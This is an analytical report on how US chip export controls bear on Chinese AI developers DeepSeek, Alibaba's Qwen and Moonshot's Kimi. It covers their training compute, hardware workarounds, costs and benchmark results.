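The chip-hours are plausible. At 250 billion operations per token, each H800 would have performed about 386 trillion operations a second, close to the 385 trillion that Zhao and colleagues measured. That is 39 per cent of the chip's top speed in 16-bit arithmetic, and large training runs often reach about 40 per cent. But all these numbers come from DeepSeek. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, pointed out in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that outsiders can verify the size of the model but not the number of tokens.

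The $5.6 million covers only the final run. DeepSeek said it excludes earlier research and trial runs. It also excludes salaries and the price of the chips. The 2,048 chips would have cost roughly $40 million at the $20,000 each that Amodei's figures imply. DeepSeek used an early model of the R1 series to teach V3 to reason, and 5,000 hours of post-training can hardly have covered training that model too. Estimates of V3's full cost range from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000*.

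### Working with slow links

Nvidia cut the H800's links to other chips in the same server to 400 gigabytes a second, from 900 in the H100. (It also cut the high-precision arithmetic used in scientific simulations, which hardly matters for AI.)

Slow links are a particular problem for a mixture-of-experts model. The design reduces arithmetic but adds communication between chips, which made it a poor fit for the H800, a chip with plenty of computing power but slow links. Most of V3's layers contain 256 experts, from which the routing step picks eight for each token, plus one expert that every token uses. DeepSeek spread each layer's 256 experts over 64 chips in eight servers, so a token's data has to travel to several other chips and back in almost every layer. DeepSeek found that this took about as long as the calculations themselves, so without a remedy the chips would have spent about half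 their time waiting.

One remedy was to divide the model differently among the chips. Many developers use tensor parallelism, in which several chips share each large multiplication and then combine their partial results. The chips must do this in every layer, so the method depends heavily on fast links inside a server. According to Zhao and colleagues, DeepSeek avoided it during training because the H800's links are slower. The engineers instead split the model into 16 successive stages on different chips, which pass on results only at the end of a stage. They also had to save memory, for example by recalculating some intermediate results instead of storing them.

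Chips in such a pipeline sit idle when they have no work from the stage before. DeepSeek wrote a scheduling method, DualPipe, that feeds batches of text in from both ends of the pipeline. It pairs the prediction step for one batch with the correction step for another, so that a chip can calculate for one while it moves data for the other. Nearly all the communication between experts then took place during calculation, but each chip had to hold two copies of its share of the parameters and use 20 of its 132 processing units only to move data. Even with DualPipe, gaps in the pipeline took up about a tenth of each training step.

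The engineers also changed the model to suit the cluster. An H800 can send about 160 gigabytes a second in practice to other chips in the same server, but the network between servers carries only 40 to 50 per chip. DeepSeek therefore limited routing so that each token uses experts in at most four servers. The token's data crosses the slow network once for each server, and the chips inside that server pass it on over the faster links. Without this limit, a token with eight experts in eight servers would have needed eight crossings.

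Much of this would have been useful on H100s too, although Zhao and colleagues present all of it as fitting V3 to the H800. Nvidia had slowed only the links inside the server. The network between servers would have been just as slow in an H100 cluster, and an American laboratory training the same model would also have wanted to hide that delay and limit traffic between servers. The four-server rule might even have suited the H100 better, since the links inside an H100 server are about nine times as fast as the network, compared with four times for the H800. Giving up tensor parallelism is the clearest example of a choice DeepSeek made because of the restriction.

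### Savings any laboratory would want

DeepSeek's other big savings, which had little to do with slow links, came from using 8-bit numbers where developers usually train with 16-bit ones. An H800 can in theory calculate twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, which also take half as much memory and half as long to send. But 8 bits can represent at most 256 different values. If a large group of numbers shares one scale and one number is far bigger than the rest, the small ones become almost indistinguishable. DeepSeek therefore used a separate scale for each group of 128 intermediate results and each block of 128 by 128 parameters.

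The chip also lost accuracy when adding up the products, because it kept only about 14 bits of precision in its running totals. In one test with 4,096 products per sum, the error reached nearly 2 per cent. DeepSeek's software moved the total to more precise storage after every 128 products. The company tried the method on two smaller models, training each on about a trillion tokens, and their prediction error stayed within 0.25 per cent of that from 16-bit training. The H100 belongs to the same generation of chips and adds in the same way, so American developers had as much reason to want this fix.

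Compressed attention memory mainly helps with serving users. While a model writes, it keeps a record of every earlier token to avoid reprocessing the whole text. V3 compresses this record to 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 for Llama 3.1 405B. For a 100,000-token document, the record takes up 7 gigabytes of a chip's 80, instead of 52. V3 also learns to predict two tokens at a time. The second prediction is right 80 to 90 per cent of the time, which makes the model write about 1.8 times as fast.

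Nvidia hadn't reduced the H800's memory, so the restriction did not force DeepSeek to compress anything. Liang told the Chinese outlet Waves in July 2024 that the idea came from a young researcher who had been studying how attention methods had developed, and that a team then spent months making it work. In the same interview, translated by ChinaTalk as *Deepseek*, he said DeepSeek studied new designs to get stronger models from limited resources. Any laboratory with a budget has that reason, though a shortage of chips makes it more urgent. Amodei did not think the export controls were the main reason for DeepSeek's innovations.

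DeepSeek published its methods and released some of the code, so American labs could use them on larger clusters. Any advantage the methods gave DeepSeek was therefore unlikely to last.

### R1

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, started from the pre-trained version of V3 and first made a model called R1-Zero by trial and error alone. R1-Zero wrote 16 answers to each problem in mathematics, programming or logic. A program scored them, mainly by checking the final result or running the code, and the training method compared each score with the others in its group:

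advantage = (score − group's mean score) / standard deviation of the group's scores

Suppose four of the 16 answers are right and earn one point each, while the others earn nothing. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If all 16 get the same score, the model learns nothing from that problem. An older method, PPO, uses a second model of about the same size to predict how well an answer will score. DeepSeek's method uses the group's average instead, which saves memory and compute.

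R1-Zero's success rate on a 2024 American school mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent during training. Its answers became much longer, and it increasingly rechecked its work, although DeepSeek had given it no examples of this. Its answers also mixed Chinese and English and were hard to read. To make R1, DeepSeek added training on thousands of worked examples in a conversational style, then on about 800,000 further examples, followed by a last round that also rewarded helpfulness and safety.

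These are the scores, in per cent, that DeepSeek gave for V3, R1 and OpenAI's o1:

| Test | Subject | V3 | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 39.2 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| MATH-500 | Mathematics | 90.2 | 97.3 | 96.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | Short programming problems | 36.2 | 65.9 | 63.4 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 59.1 | 71.5 | 75.7 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Repairing real software | 42.0 | 49.2 | 48.9 |
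| Aider-Polyglot | Editing code in several languages | 49.6 | 53.3 | 61.7 |
| SimpleQA | Recall of obscure facts | 24.9 | 30.1 | 47.0 |

R1 matched OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and short programming problems, where a program can easily check an answer. It was far behind o1 at recalling facts, which models learn mostly in pre-training. That gap may reflect the modest size of V3's pre-training run, but OpenAI has not said how large o1's was. DeepSeek took o1's scores from official reports because o1 was hard to access from mainland China.

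DeepSeek did not say what R1 had cost until September 2025, when *Nature* published a revised version of the paper, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. Training on 512 H800s took 198 hours for R1-Zero and about 80 hours for R1. Preparing examples took another 5,000 chip-hours. The total was 147,000 chip-hours, about 5 per cent of the number used for V3, or $294,000 at $2 an hour. The $294,000 excludes early experiments with a smaller model on A100s and, as Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* pointed out, the roughly $6 million spent on V3 itself.

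### The dispute of January 2025

V3's low cost had been known for a month when R1 came out, but R1 drew the public's attention. Within two weeks DeepSeek's assistant had overtaken ChatGPT as the top-rated free app in Apple's American store, according to Fortune (2025). Fidelity's *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation* recounts that investors sold technology shares around the world, and Nvidia's shares fell by about 17 per cent.

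DeepSeek's results made it easy to argue against the controls. Washington had been denying China the best chips for more than two years, yet DeepSeek had matched o1 on several tests after a training run that it said cost less than $6 million. Perhaps the chips mattered less than American officials thought, or perhaps the shortage had made Chinese engineers better at working without them. Huawei's chairman has since made a similar argument about chipmaking, thanking the United States for encouraging Chinese companies to invest in research and build their own technology, according to Tom's Hardware.

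Amodei replied that V3 cost about as little as one should have expected. He was hardly neutral, since Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and he had called for stronger controls a few weeks earlier. He estimated that the cost of training a model to a given level falls about fourfold each year. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet for a few tens of millions of dollars nine to 12 months before he wrote, so an equally good model should have become three or four times cheaper to train. He judged V3 to be enough worse than Sonnet to account for another factor of two, so a cost about eight times lower would have been normal.

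By that reasoning, V3's $5.6 million is on trend if Sonnet cost about $45 million, and above the trend if Sonnet cost less. But Amodei called the fourfold annual fall a guess. In 2020 his team had estimated a 1.68-fold annual fall, counting only better algorithms, although he thought progress had sped up since. At the 1.68 rate, with the same allowance for V3's lower quality, a model on trend after a $45 million Sonnet would have cost about $13 million, so V3 would have been much cheaper than expected.

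If Amodei is right about the trend, though, DeepSeek kept up with the industry's normal fall in costs while using the weakened chip, so the weakening can't have held it back much. He largely accepts this, writing that DeepSeek did not have substantially fewer resources than American companies. He defends the controls by arguing that officials had since improved them. He argues that DeepSeek's H800s had probably shipped before the October 2023 ban, and Nvidia later confirmed that they had arrived before restrictions took effect.

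Amodei also put V3 seven to ten months behind the American models it resembled. Epoch AI's index gives a gap of only 3.4 to 6.2 months, but it compares release dates, whereas Amodei compared training dates.

Amodei found R1 less impressive than V3. Companies had only just started training models to reason in this way, and he thought raising spending from $100,000 to $1 million was enough for huge gains. He therefore expected that any company with a strong pre-trained model could produce something like R1 until the leaders were spending hundreds of millions of dollars on this stage. The $294,000 that DeepSeek reported eight months later is within the range he gave for early spending. Amodei took no position on reports that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of Western models.

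His larger argument was that cheaper training makes chips more valuable, because a company that finds a way to train twice as efficiently usually spends the same money on a better model. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to need millions of chips and to arrive most likely in 2026 or 2027. He thought well-enforced controls could keep China from getting that many, since smugglers might hide $1 billion worth of chips but probably not $100 billion worth. A training run on 2,048 chips is too small to show whether he was right.

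Liang told Waves that money had never been DeepSeek's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". He said this to a Chinese audience five months before V3, when DeepSeek was not yet part of any American debate about export controls.

Yet he also described a handicap unrelated to chips. He estimated that the best Chinese laboratories needed twice as much compute as the best foreign ones because of their model designs and training methods, and twice as much again because they got less out of their data. With compute at the frontier quadrupling every year, a fourfold handicap would put China a year behind even if it had as many chips. V3 probably removed part of this handicap. China could therefore have been catching up in methods while falling further behind in chips, so the short lag of January 2025 does not show that the chip shortage had no effect.

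Zhao and colleagues give more specific evidence that it did. The network they built for V3 could have connected 16,384 chips, but "policy and regulatory constraints" kept the number to just over 2,000. They don't say which policies, though the American chip rules are the obvious candidate. A full network running at the same efficiency for 54 days would have performed about 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, two-thirds of what Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B.

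### How many chips DeepSeek owned

The size of V3's cluster is a poor guide to DeepSeek's total chip supply. According to ChinaTalk, the company publicly admitted to owning 10,000 A100s, while Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis guessed that it had more than 50,000 Hopper chips, a generation that includes the H100, H800 and H20. Even the 10,000 A100s could outperform the whole V3 cluster, since an A100 does about a third as much arithmetic as an H800.

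Amodei repeated the figure of 50,000 chips but warned that it might be wrong. He valued such a fleet at about $1 billion and guessed that its size was within a factor of two or three of what the major American laboratories had. SemiAnalysis described the fleet as a mixture of H100s, H800s and H20s. DeepSeek could have bought the H800s and H20s legally, but any H100s must have been smuggled.

In June 2025, American officials told Reuters that DeepSeek had obtained large volumes of H100s after the controls began. Nvidia responded that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s, according to the Reuters story carried by CTV News. These claims could both be true, since DeepSeek could have owned smuggled H100s and still trained its best-known model on H800s. Reuters also treated the *Nature* paper's mention of A100s as DeepSeek's first acknowledgement that it had any, which is hard to reconcile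 with ChinaTalk's account.

The two figures lead to opposite conclusions about how short of chips DeepSeek was. At the speed of the V3 run, 2,048 H800s would take about four and a half years to perform 10²⁶ FLOP. Fifty thousand would take about ten weeks, or longer if many of them were H20s. If Patel's guess was right, DeepSeek had chosen to use a small part of its fleet for V3, and the controls had left it with nearly as much hardware as some American competitors. If it owned only the A100s and a few thousand H800s, the shortage was severe and V3 is much more impressive engineering. Zhao and colleagues' remarks about regulatory constraints fit the second account better, but they described one training network, not all the hardware the company owned.

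### The H800 and the later rules

The October 2023 rule limited how much arithmetic a chip sold to China could perform, and DeepSeek's way of coping with slow links doesn't overcome that limit. Pre-training V3 on 2,048 H20s, the much slower chips that replaced the H800, would have taken almost a year instead of 54 days, or somewhat less if the slower chips spent less time waiting for data. A laboratory could make up for the slower speed by buying 13,500 H20s, as long as they stayed on sale. Sparse experts and 8-bit arithmetic would still help, but V3 already used both, so the estimate of almost a year includes their savings.

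Newer American hardware has also moved further ahead in how fast chips exchange data. Zhao and colleagues calculated that the network between their servers limits V3 to 67 tokens a second for each user, even under ideal conditions. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, which joins 72 newer chips with very fast links, would raise the theoretical limit to about 1,200. Nobody had tested that figure, and real systems are slower, but the difference matters more now that developers use so much of their compute to have models write and grade their own attempts. R1 needed little of this work compared with its successors.

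V3 is also poor evidence about how a Chinese laboratory would manage without Nvidia. DeepSeek's engineers relied on Nvidia's chips, links and network cards, and wrote parts of their software in the chips' low-level instructions. DeepSeek later tried to train a model on Huawei's chips and failed.

The case does show that a ban on sales takes effect slowly, because companies can keep using the chips they already have. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s about a year after the October 2023 rule made them illegal to sell to China, and it was still using them for R1.

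## Alibaba's Qwen and the split between training models and serving users

DeepSeek was a small company when it trained V3, and it used chips it already owned. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud computing group that develops the Qwen models, has far more money and customers. It has to train new models while running AI for its own apps and for the businesses that rent its computers, and it can't buy enough good chips for both.

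### From Qwen2.5 to Qwen4-Max

| Model | Released | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated training compute, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | September 2024 | 72 billion | 72 billion | 18 trillion | 7.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | April 2025 | 235 billion | 22 billion | 36 trillion | 4.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | February 2026 | 397 billion | 17 billion | – | – |
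| Qwen3.8-Max | August 2026 | 2.4 trillion | 95 billion | – | 2.1 × 10²⁵ if 36 trillion tokens |
| Qwen4-Max | November 2026 | 2.4 trillion | 71 billion | – | 1.5 × 10²⁵ if 36 trillion tokens |

Qwen2.5 models ranged from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, according to *CausalMix* (2026). The largest was a dense model, but for its next flagship Alibaba switched to a mixture of experts, which uses only 22 billion of its 235 billion parameters for each token, according to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) reports that Alibaba trained Qwen3 on about 36 trillion tokens. That was twice as many as for Qwen2.5, yet training the new flagship took about 40 per cent less compute than training the largest Qwen2.5 model, and serving it takes less than a third as much arithmetic per token.

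Alibaba built Qwen3.8-Max by enlarging the Qwen3.5 design to about six times as many total parameters, and Qwen4-Max is the same size. Any estimate of Qwen4-Max's training compute depends on a guess about how much text Alibaba used. If Alibaba again used 36 trillion tokens, the run took about three times as much compute as Qwen3 but less than a sixth of 10²⁶ FLOP. Ten thousand H100s could finish it in about six weeks. Alibaba is large enough to find that many chips for six weeks, so the final training run is unlikely to be where the chip shortage hurts it most.

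Alibaba released Qwen4-Max on 16 November 2026 without its weights. It had published the weights of only one earlier Max model, Qwen3.8-Max, according to *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum, although *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) contrasts the release with earlier Qwen flagships. Alibaba still plans to publish smaller Qwen4 models. Keeping the largest one closed brings in revenue because customers have to use Alibaba's own services, but Alibaba's chips must then do all the serving. With open weights, other companies would run the model on their own chips. Alibaba presumably expects to have enough chips for serving, or else needs the revenue badly.

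In the scores Alibaba published, Qwen4-Max came first on four of 16 benchmarks. It beat Claude Opus 5.5 on one coding test, 75.7 to 74.2. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at a computer's command line, it scored 48.5, compared with 59.6 for Opus 5.5 and 67.2 for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1.

### Where Alibaba gets its compute

Alibaba bought Nvidia chips while the rules allowed it, and it could buy the H20 until spring 2025. Outsiders can only guess how many Nvidia chips it still has. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026), a paper by the Qwen team, describes training software that uses CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, so Alibaba was probably still training on Nvidia chips in the summer of 2026.

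Some of those chips may have been abroad. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance, the company behind TikTok and the Doubao models, were training their latest models in South-East Asian data centres. The story, which ran in The Irish Times as *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025), relied on two people with direct knowledge, who said offshore training had increased steadily since Washington moved to restrict the H20 in April. Chinese companies typically leased data centres owned and run by non-Chinese firms. This was legal, although an American rule of November 2026 now restricts it.

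Although the H20 is a poor training chip, losing it may have pushed training abroad because, without new H20s, the companies had to serve more users on chips that could otherwise have trained models. They couldn't move all their training, because Chinese companies are not allowed to take private data out of the country. When a Chinese client wants a model adapted to its own data, the training has to stay in China.

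Alibaba and ByteDance did not respond to the Financial Times, and Reuters said in *China’s tech giants move AI model training overseas to access Nvidia chips* (2025) that it could not immediately verify the story. In November 2026 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told investors that changes in compute policy in various parts of the world would affect the company's data centres, according to 钛媒体's *吴泳铭：建设超过20GW规模全球数据中心的目标可能下调*. Wu's remark shows that foreign compute matters to Alibaba, but it doesn't establish that the company trained Qwen on it.

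Wu has been much more open about T-Head, Alibaba's chip division. Since August 2026, Alibaba Cloud has rented out systems that link many of T-Head's Zhenwu M890 chips and can run models of more than 2 trillion parameters (饶, 2026, *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿*). T-Head's next chip, the V900, should have three times the M890's computing power and go into mass production in early 2027, according to *外卖翻篇，阿里把钱砸向AI* (Wang, 2026).

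Wu said on the same call that Alibaba is already training its next Qwen model on T-Head chips. Ganglani (2026), in *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips*, quotes him as saying that the current chips can already fully support the training of very large models, but Yicai Global's *China's Alibaba to Use More Domestic Computing Power* (2026) reports that he expected T-Head's chips to reach that point by the first quarter of 2027. Yicai's version fits the V900's timetable better. Wu also had a reason to sound confident, since Alibaba is preparing to sell shares in T-Head on the Hong Kong stock exchange.

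Wang writes that Chinese companies had until then usually trained on foreign chips and served users on Chinese ones. Wu now wants to use T-Head's best chips first for developing models and for a few close partners. For inference, he wants to buy a mix of other chips, including other Chinese ones. He expects T-Head to supply the vast majority of Alibaba's new AI chips after 2027.

### How serving users slows the next model

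A chip that is serving users can't train the next model at the same time. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips, of which 80,000 serve users and 20,000 do research and training. If use grows by an eighth, serving needs another 10,000 chips. If the company can't buy them, it must either take half the chips used for research and training or limit what its customers can do.

A company short of chips can cut research more easily than service to users, because nobody outside the company notices. The models on sale came from experiments run months earlier, so their scores don't change. Customers notice the shortage once the company caps their use, raises prices or moves them to a smaller model. Benchmark scores suffer later, and only if the next model is late or weaker than it would have been. A lag measured from released models can therefore stay short for some time after a shortage begins.

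Serving takes so many chips because it runs continuously. Generating a trillion tokens with Qwen4-Max takes about 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP. A service that handled a trillion tokens a day would do as much arithmetic in 108 days as a training run on 36 trillion tokens. That arithmetic would also take more chip time than it does in training, because chips serving users spend much of their time waiting for data from memory.

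At a conference in Beijing on 10 January 2026, Justin Lin, then the technical lead for Qwen, said that American compute might exceed China's by "one to two orders of magnitude". He added that OpenAI and others put a huge amount of their compute into research on the next generation of models, whereas at Qwen "just fulfilling delivery requirements already consumes the vast majority of our compute". The quotations are from the translation in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*, and Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models* translates the passage similarly.

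The two disadvantages multiply. Suppose an American company has ten times as many chips as a Chinese one. If the American company uses half of its chips to serve users and the Chinese company uses 80 per cent, the American company has 25 times as many left for research. Lin's tenfold to hundredfold range was a rough estimate he gave in a panel discussion, but he was in a good position to know how Qwen used its own chips.

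The moderator also asked him how likely it was that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese in three to five years. Lin put it at 20 per cent and called that very optimistic. (Liu, in *China’s AI industry looks unstoppable in the race to best US rivals*, quotes him as saying "Below 20 percent", but both translated transcripts have 20.) He attributed the low odds partly to chips. He also thought wealthy Americans were more willing than wealthy Chinese to fund risky ideas, though he saw this changing among younger people in China. Yao Shunyu of Tencent, another large Chinese technology company, thought the probability "quite high", provided China could solve its problems with chip production and software.

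The Qwen team's paper illustrates how research chips are used. The engineers compared three designs for how a model looks back over earlier text, training a small model with 3 billion active parameters on 480 billion tokens for each design. By the usual estimate, one such test takes 8.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, or about six hours on 1,000 H100s. That is little compute, but developing a new model requires many tests, and short ones can mislead. When the engineers removed the information about each token's position from some layers, pre-training went almost the same as before, but after post-training the changed model was much more likely to keep writing without stopping. A team with few spare chips can run fewer of the long tests that catch such faults.

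Lin also saw an advantage in being short of chips. He said that poor laboratories have to fit their models and software closely to their hardware, while rich ones waste chips. Some of Qwen's results support him. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, the model that came out of those tests, has only 6 billion active parameters. Before post-training, it beat the much larger Qwen3.5 flagship on eight of 14 benchmarks and trailed by at most 2.6 points on the other six, with about a ninth of the training compute. Qwen4-Max needs less computing to serve. On an internal Alibaba test it used 24 to 35 per cent fewer tokens per task than Qwen3.8-Max. Because it also has fewer active parameters, it does roughly half as much arithmetic per task, so the same chips can serve nearly twice as many tasks. But American companies want such savings too, as with DeepSeek's 8-bit arithmetic.

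But Alibaba had already missed one chance to fit its models and chips together. In 2021 its chip designers asked Lin whether large models would still use the Transformer design in three years, about the time it takes to develop a new chip. He told them he didn't know whether he would still be at Alibaba by then. Models did keep using the Transformer, and he regrets not pushing the chip team harder. T-Head might otherwise have had a suitable chip sooner.

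The American rule of November 2026 gave rare evidence that chip restrictions can affect training and serving differently. Tencent's chief strategy officer, James Mitchell, told investors that the company saw no impact on its cloud business, which mainly runs inference and could do so on a "surprisingly limited number" of Chinese chips. Its president, Martin Lau, admitted on the same call that Tencent would now take longer to train the next version of its Hunyuan model. Lau's admission is more believable than Mitchell's reassurance, because executives have an incentive to reassure investors. Alibaba's Wu said it was too early to know how the rule would affect Qwen, but he expected it to affect the company's products and services in 2027. He cut his forecast for cloud revenue growth from 50 per cent to between 30 and 45 per cent. Chinese chips evidently do not yet cover all the serving Alibaba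 had planned.

### Chips or capital

In February 2025 Alibaba promised to invest 380 billion yuan, a little over $53 billion, in cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. By Wang's count, it spent 244 billion yuan in the six quarters to September 2026, or 64 per cent of the total in half the time. Amazon, which also combines online shopping with cloud computing, told investors in February 2026 that it expected about $200 billion of capital spending that year, nearly four times Alibaba's original three-year plan. Alibaba has since sped up, spending at a rate of about $35 billion a year from April to September 2026, but Amazon's figure is still nearly six times as large. Both companies' totals include some spending unrelated to AI.

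Even this much strains Alibaba's finances. In the June quarter of 2026 its capital spending rose 75 per cent and its profit fell 76 per cent, according to TechNode's *Alibaba’s AI spending lifts capex 75% as quarterly profit falls 76%* (2026). In August it raised 80 billion Hong Kong dollars for AI by selling new shares. In the September quarter it spent 34.5 billion yuan more cash than it took in. The division that develops Qwen and its apps lost 10.5 billion yuan, three times as much as a year earlier, partly because of the cost of serving the Qwen app's users.

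Alibaba could still have afforded many more Nvidia chips than it could get. American licences reportedly allowed each approved Chinese company to buy up to 75,000 H200s. Even at $40,000 each, that many would have cost $3 billion, less than half of Alibaba's capital spending in the September quarter. With 75,000 H200s, Alibaba could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in under six weeks.

Wu's reaction to the November rule also suggests that chips limited Alibaba more than money did. He told investors that Alibaba might lower its target of more than 20 gigawatts of data centres worldwide by 2032 and might reduce capital spending somewhat. If Alibaba had been short only of money, a rule about chips would have given it no reason to spend less.

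The shortages of chips and capital also worsen each other. Alibaba attributes part of the rise in its spending to more expensive chip components, and slower cloud growth leaves it less money for the next generation of hardware. But some of the gap in capital has other causes. Yao pointed out that American businesses are more willing to pay for AI, which gives American companies revenue that Alibaba would lack even with unlimited chips.

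In 2026, chip supply probably limited Qwen's training more than money did. With unrestricted access to Nvidia's chips, Alibaba could have afforded a training run several times larger than Qwen4-Max's. It still could not have afforded to run as many experiments or serve as many users as a company that spends six times as much, so some of its disadvantage would have remained.

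## Moonshot's Kimi models, which rely on rented Nvidia chips

Moonshot, a Beijing start-up, has no cloud business like Alibaba's to supply it with chips, so it rents them. People who spoke to Reuters in November 2026 said it prefers overseas providers. Renting restricted chips abroad was largely legal until the American rule of November 2026. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, about five months behind the American frontier.

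### From K2 to K3

Moonshot has released a major model about every six months. According to *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), K2 came out in July 2025, K2.5 on 27 January 2026 and K3 on 16 July, with a smaller update, K2.6, on 20 April.

The Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025) reports that Moonshot trained K2, which has about 32 billion active parameters, on 15.5 trillion tokens. That gives an estimated training compute of 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly less than DeepSeek V3 used. The run had no loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in error that can force engineers to repeat part of the training.

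Moonshot published K3's design in detail but not the number or type of chips, the number of training tokens or the chip-hours, as Tencent's technology news service (腾讯科技) points out in *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*. Any estimate of K3's training compute therefore depends on a guess about the number of tokens. The lower figure in this table assumes that K3 used as many as K2, and the higher one assumes that it used 36 trillion, as Alibaba did for Qwen3.

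| | K2 | K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 1.04 trillion | 2.78 trillion |
| Active parameters | 32.6 billion | 104.2 billion |
| Layers | 61 | 93 |
| Experts to choose from in each layer | 384 | 896 |
| Experts chosen for each token | 8 | 16 |
| Longest text, in tokens | 128,000 | 1 million |
| Training tokens | 15.5 trillion | – |
| Estimated training compute, in FLOP | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 1.0 to 2.3 × 10²⁵ |

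K3 would have needed 160 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, so it was almost certainly well below that.

腾讯科技 guesses that Moonshot has access to several thousand chips equivalent to Nvidia's Hopper generation, but not to large installations of the newer GB200 NVL72. That would be enough to train K3, since 5,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of their top speed could finish its pre-training in eight weeks on the lower estimate and 19 on the higher one. At the $2 per chip-hour that DeepSeek assumed for V3, this would cost between $13 million and $31 million. Experiments, failed runs and post-training would add to the cost, perhaps several times over, but a well-funded start-up can afford to rent this many chips if a supplier is allowed to rent to it.

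### How K3 saves compute

K3's most important saving is in attention, the step that relates each token to earlier text. Ordinary attention compares each token with every earlier one, so doubling a text's length takes about four times as many comparisons. K3 accepts texts eight times as long as K2 did, which would require 64 times as many comparisons in every layer with ordinary attention.

In 69 of the 93 layers, Moonshot replaced these comparisons with a method it calls Kimi Delta Attention, which keeps a memory of fixed size. For each token, the layer first lets parts of the memory fade. It then looks up what the memory holds under the token's key, a list of numbers that works as a label, and corrects the entry:

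new memory = faded memory + strength × key × (new value − value found under that key)

These layers do the same amount of work per token however long the text is. But their fixed memory can't hold every detail of a million tokens, so Moonshot put a full-attention layer after every three of them and another at the end. K3 has 24 full-attention layers, compared with 61 in K2.

The engineers also adjusted the method to suit the chips. In an earlier version, a part of the memory could fade to almost nothing in one step. Scaling the numbers back up could then require factors too large for the usual 16-bit format, so the software did some of the calculations pair by pair. K3 keeps at least 0.67 per cent of each part at every step, which makes the factors small enough for the chips' fast matrix circuits to do all the calculations, according to *Kimi K3*, arxiviq's summary of the technical report.

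K3 sends each token to 16 experts, up from eight in K2, which would normally double the traffic between chips in each layer. Moonshot avoided this with a method that Nvidia proposed in January, which compresses the list of numbers describing each token from 7,168 to 3,584 before sending it. The 16 experts together receive 57,344 numbers per token, the same total as K2's eight. K3 still sends more data overall because it has 50% more layers.

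Heavily used experts cause another delay, because the chips that hold them receive more tokens and the other chips have to wait for them to finish. Moonshot's MoonEP software copies these experts onto other chips so that every chip handles the same number of tokens.

According to *Kimi K3* (2026), the model's technical report, these changes and better training data made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as K2. This means that a given amount of compute, used in the best way, produces as much capability as 2.5 times that amount did for K2. In its release statement, *Kimi K3开放日*, Moonshot (月之暗面) says it achieved this with compute that was "not ample" (并不宽裕).

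Moonshot measured the 2.5-fold gain itself, and the gain took a year. That rate lies between Amodei's two estimates of the industry's yearly progress, 1.68-fold and fourfold, so it can be explained without supposing that the chip shortage made Moonshot's engineers unusually inventive. K3 also used three to seven times as much raw compute as K2, if Moonshot trained it on at least as much text. More hardware thus contributed at least as much to K3 as better methods did, and a tighter chip supply would have directly reduced hardware's contribution.

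Post-training probably took a lot of compute too. Moonshot trained K3 by trial and error on long tasks such as repairing software, for which the model needs a temporary, isolated computer to work on. Moonshot created 51,219,741 of these computers for training and testing, according to 许 (2026), in *一百万Token之外，Kimi K3开始学习“暂停*. They run on ordinary processors and spent up to 98 per cent of their time waiting for the model, which runs on AI chips, to write its next step. Moonshot therefore built software that pauses a waiting computer, frees its processor and memory, and restarts it in as little as 49 milliseconds.

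Moonshot trained separate versions of K3 for general, agent and coding work at three levels of effort, then combined them into one model. Like Z.ai, Moonshot faces accusations that it trained on the outputs of American models.

### How close K3 came

Moonshot's announcement, Kimi (2026), admits that K3 trails Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall. These are some of the scores it gives:

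| Test | Subject | K3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE Marathon | Long software projects | 42.0 | 35.0 | 39.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Work at a computer's command line | 88.3 | 84.6 | 88.8 |
| DeepSWE | Software engineering | 67.5 | 70.0 | 73.0 |
| BrowseComp | Finding facts on the web | 91.2 | 88.0 | 90.4 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 93.5 | 92.6 | 94.1 |
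| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | Very hard academic questions | 43.5 | 53.3 | 44.5 |
| GDPval-AA v2 | Professional work, as a rating | 1668 | 1760 | 1748 |

On this evidence, K3 matched the two best American models in parts of programming and web research, but trailed Fable 5 by ten points on the academic questions, which require broad knowledge. The last row uses the chess rating system, in which a 92-point deficit means that judges should prefer K3's work to Fable 5's about 37 per cent of the time.

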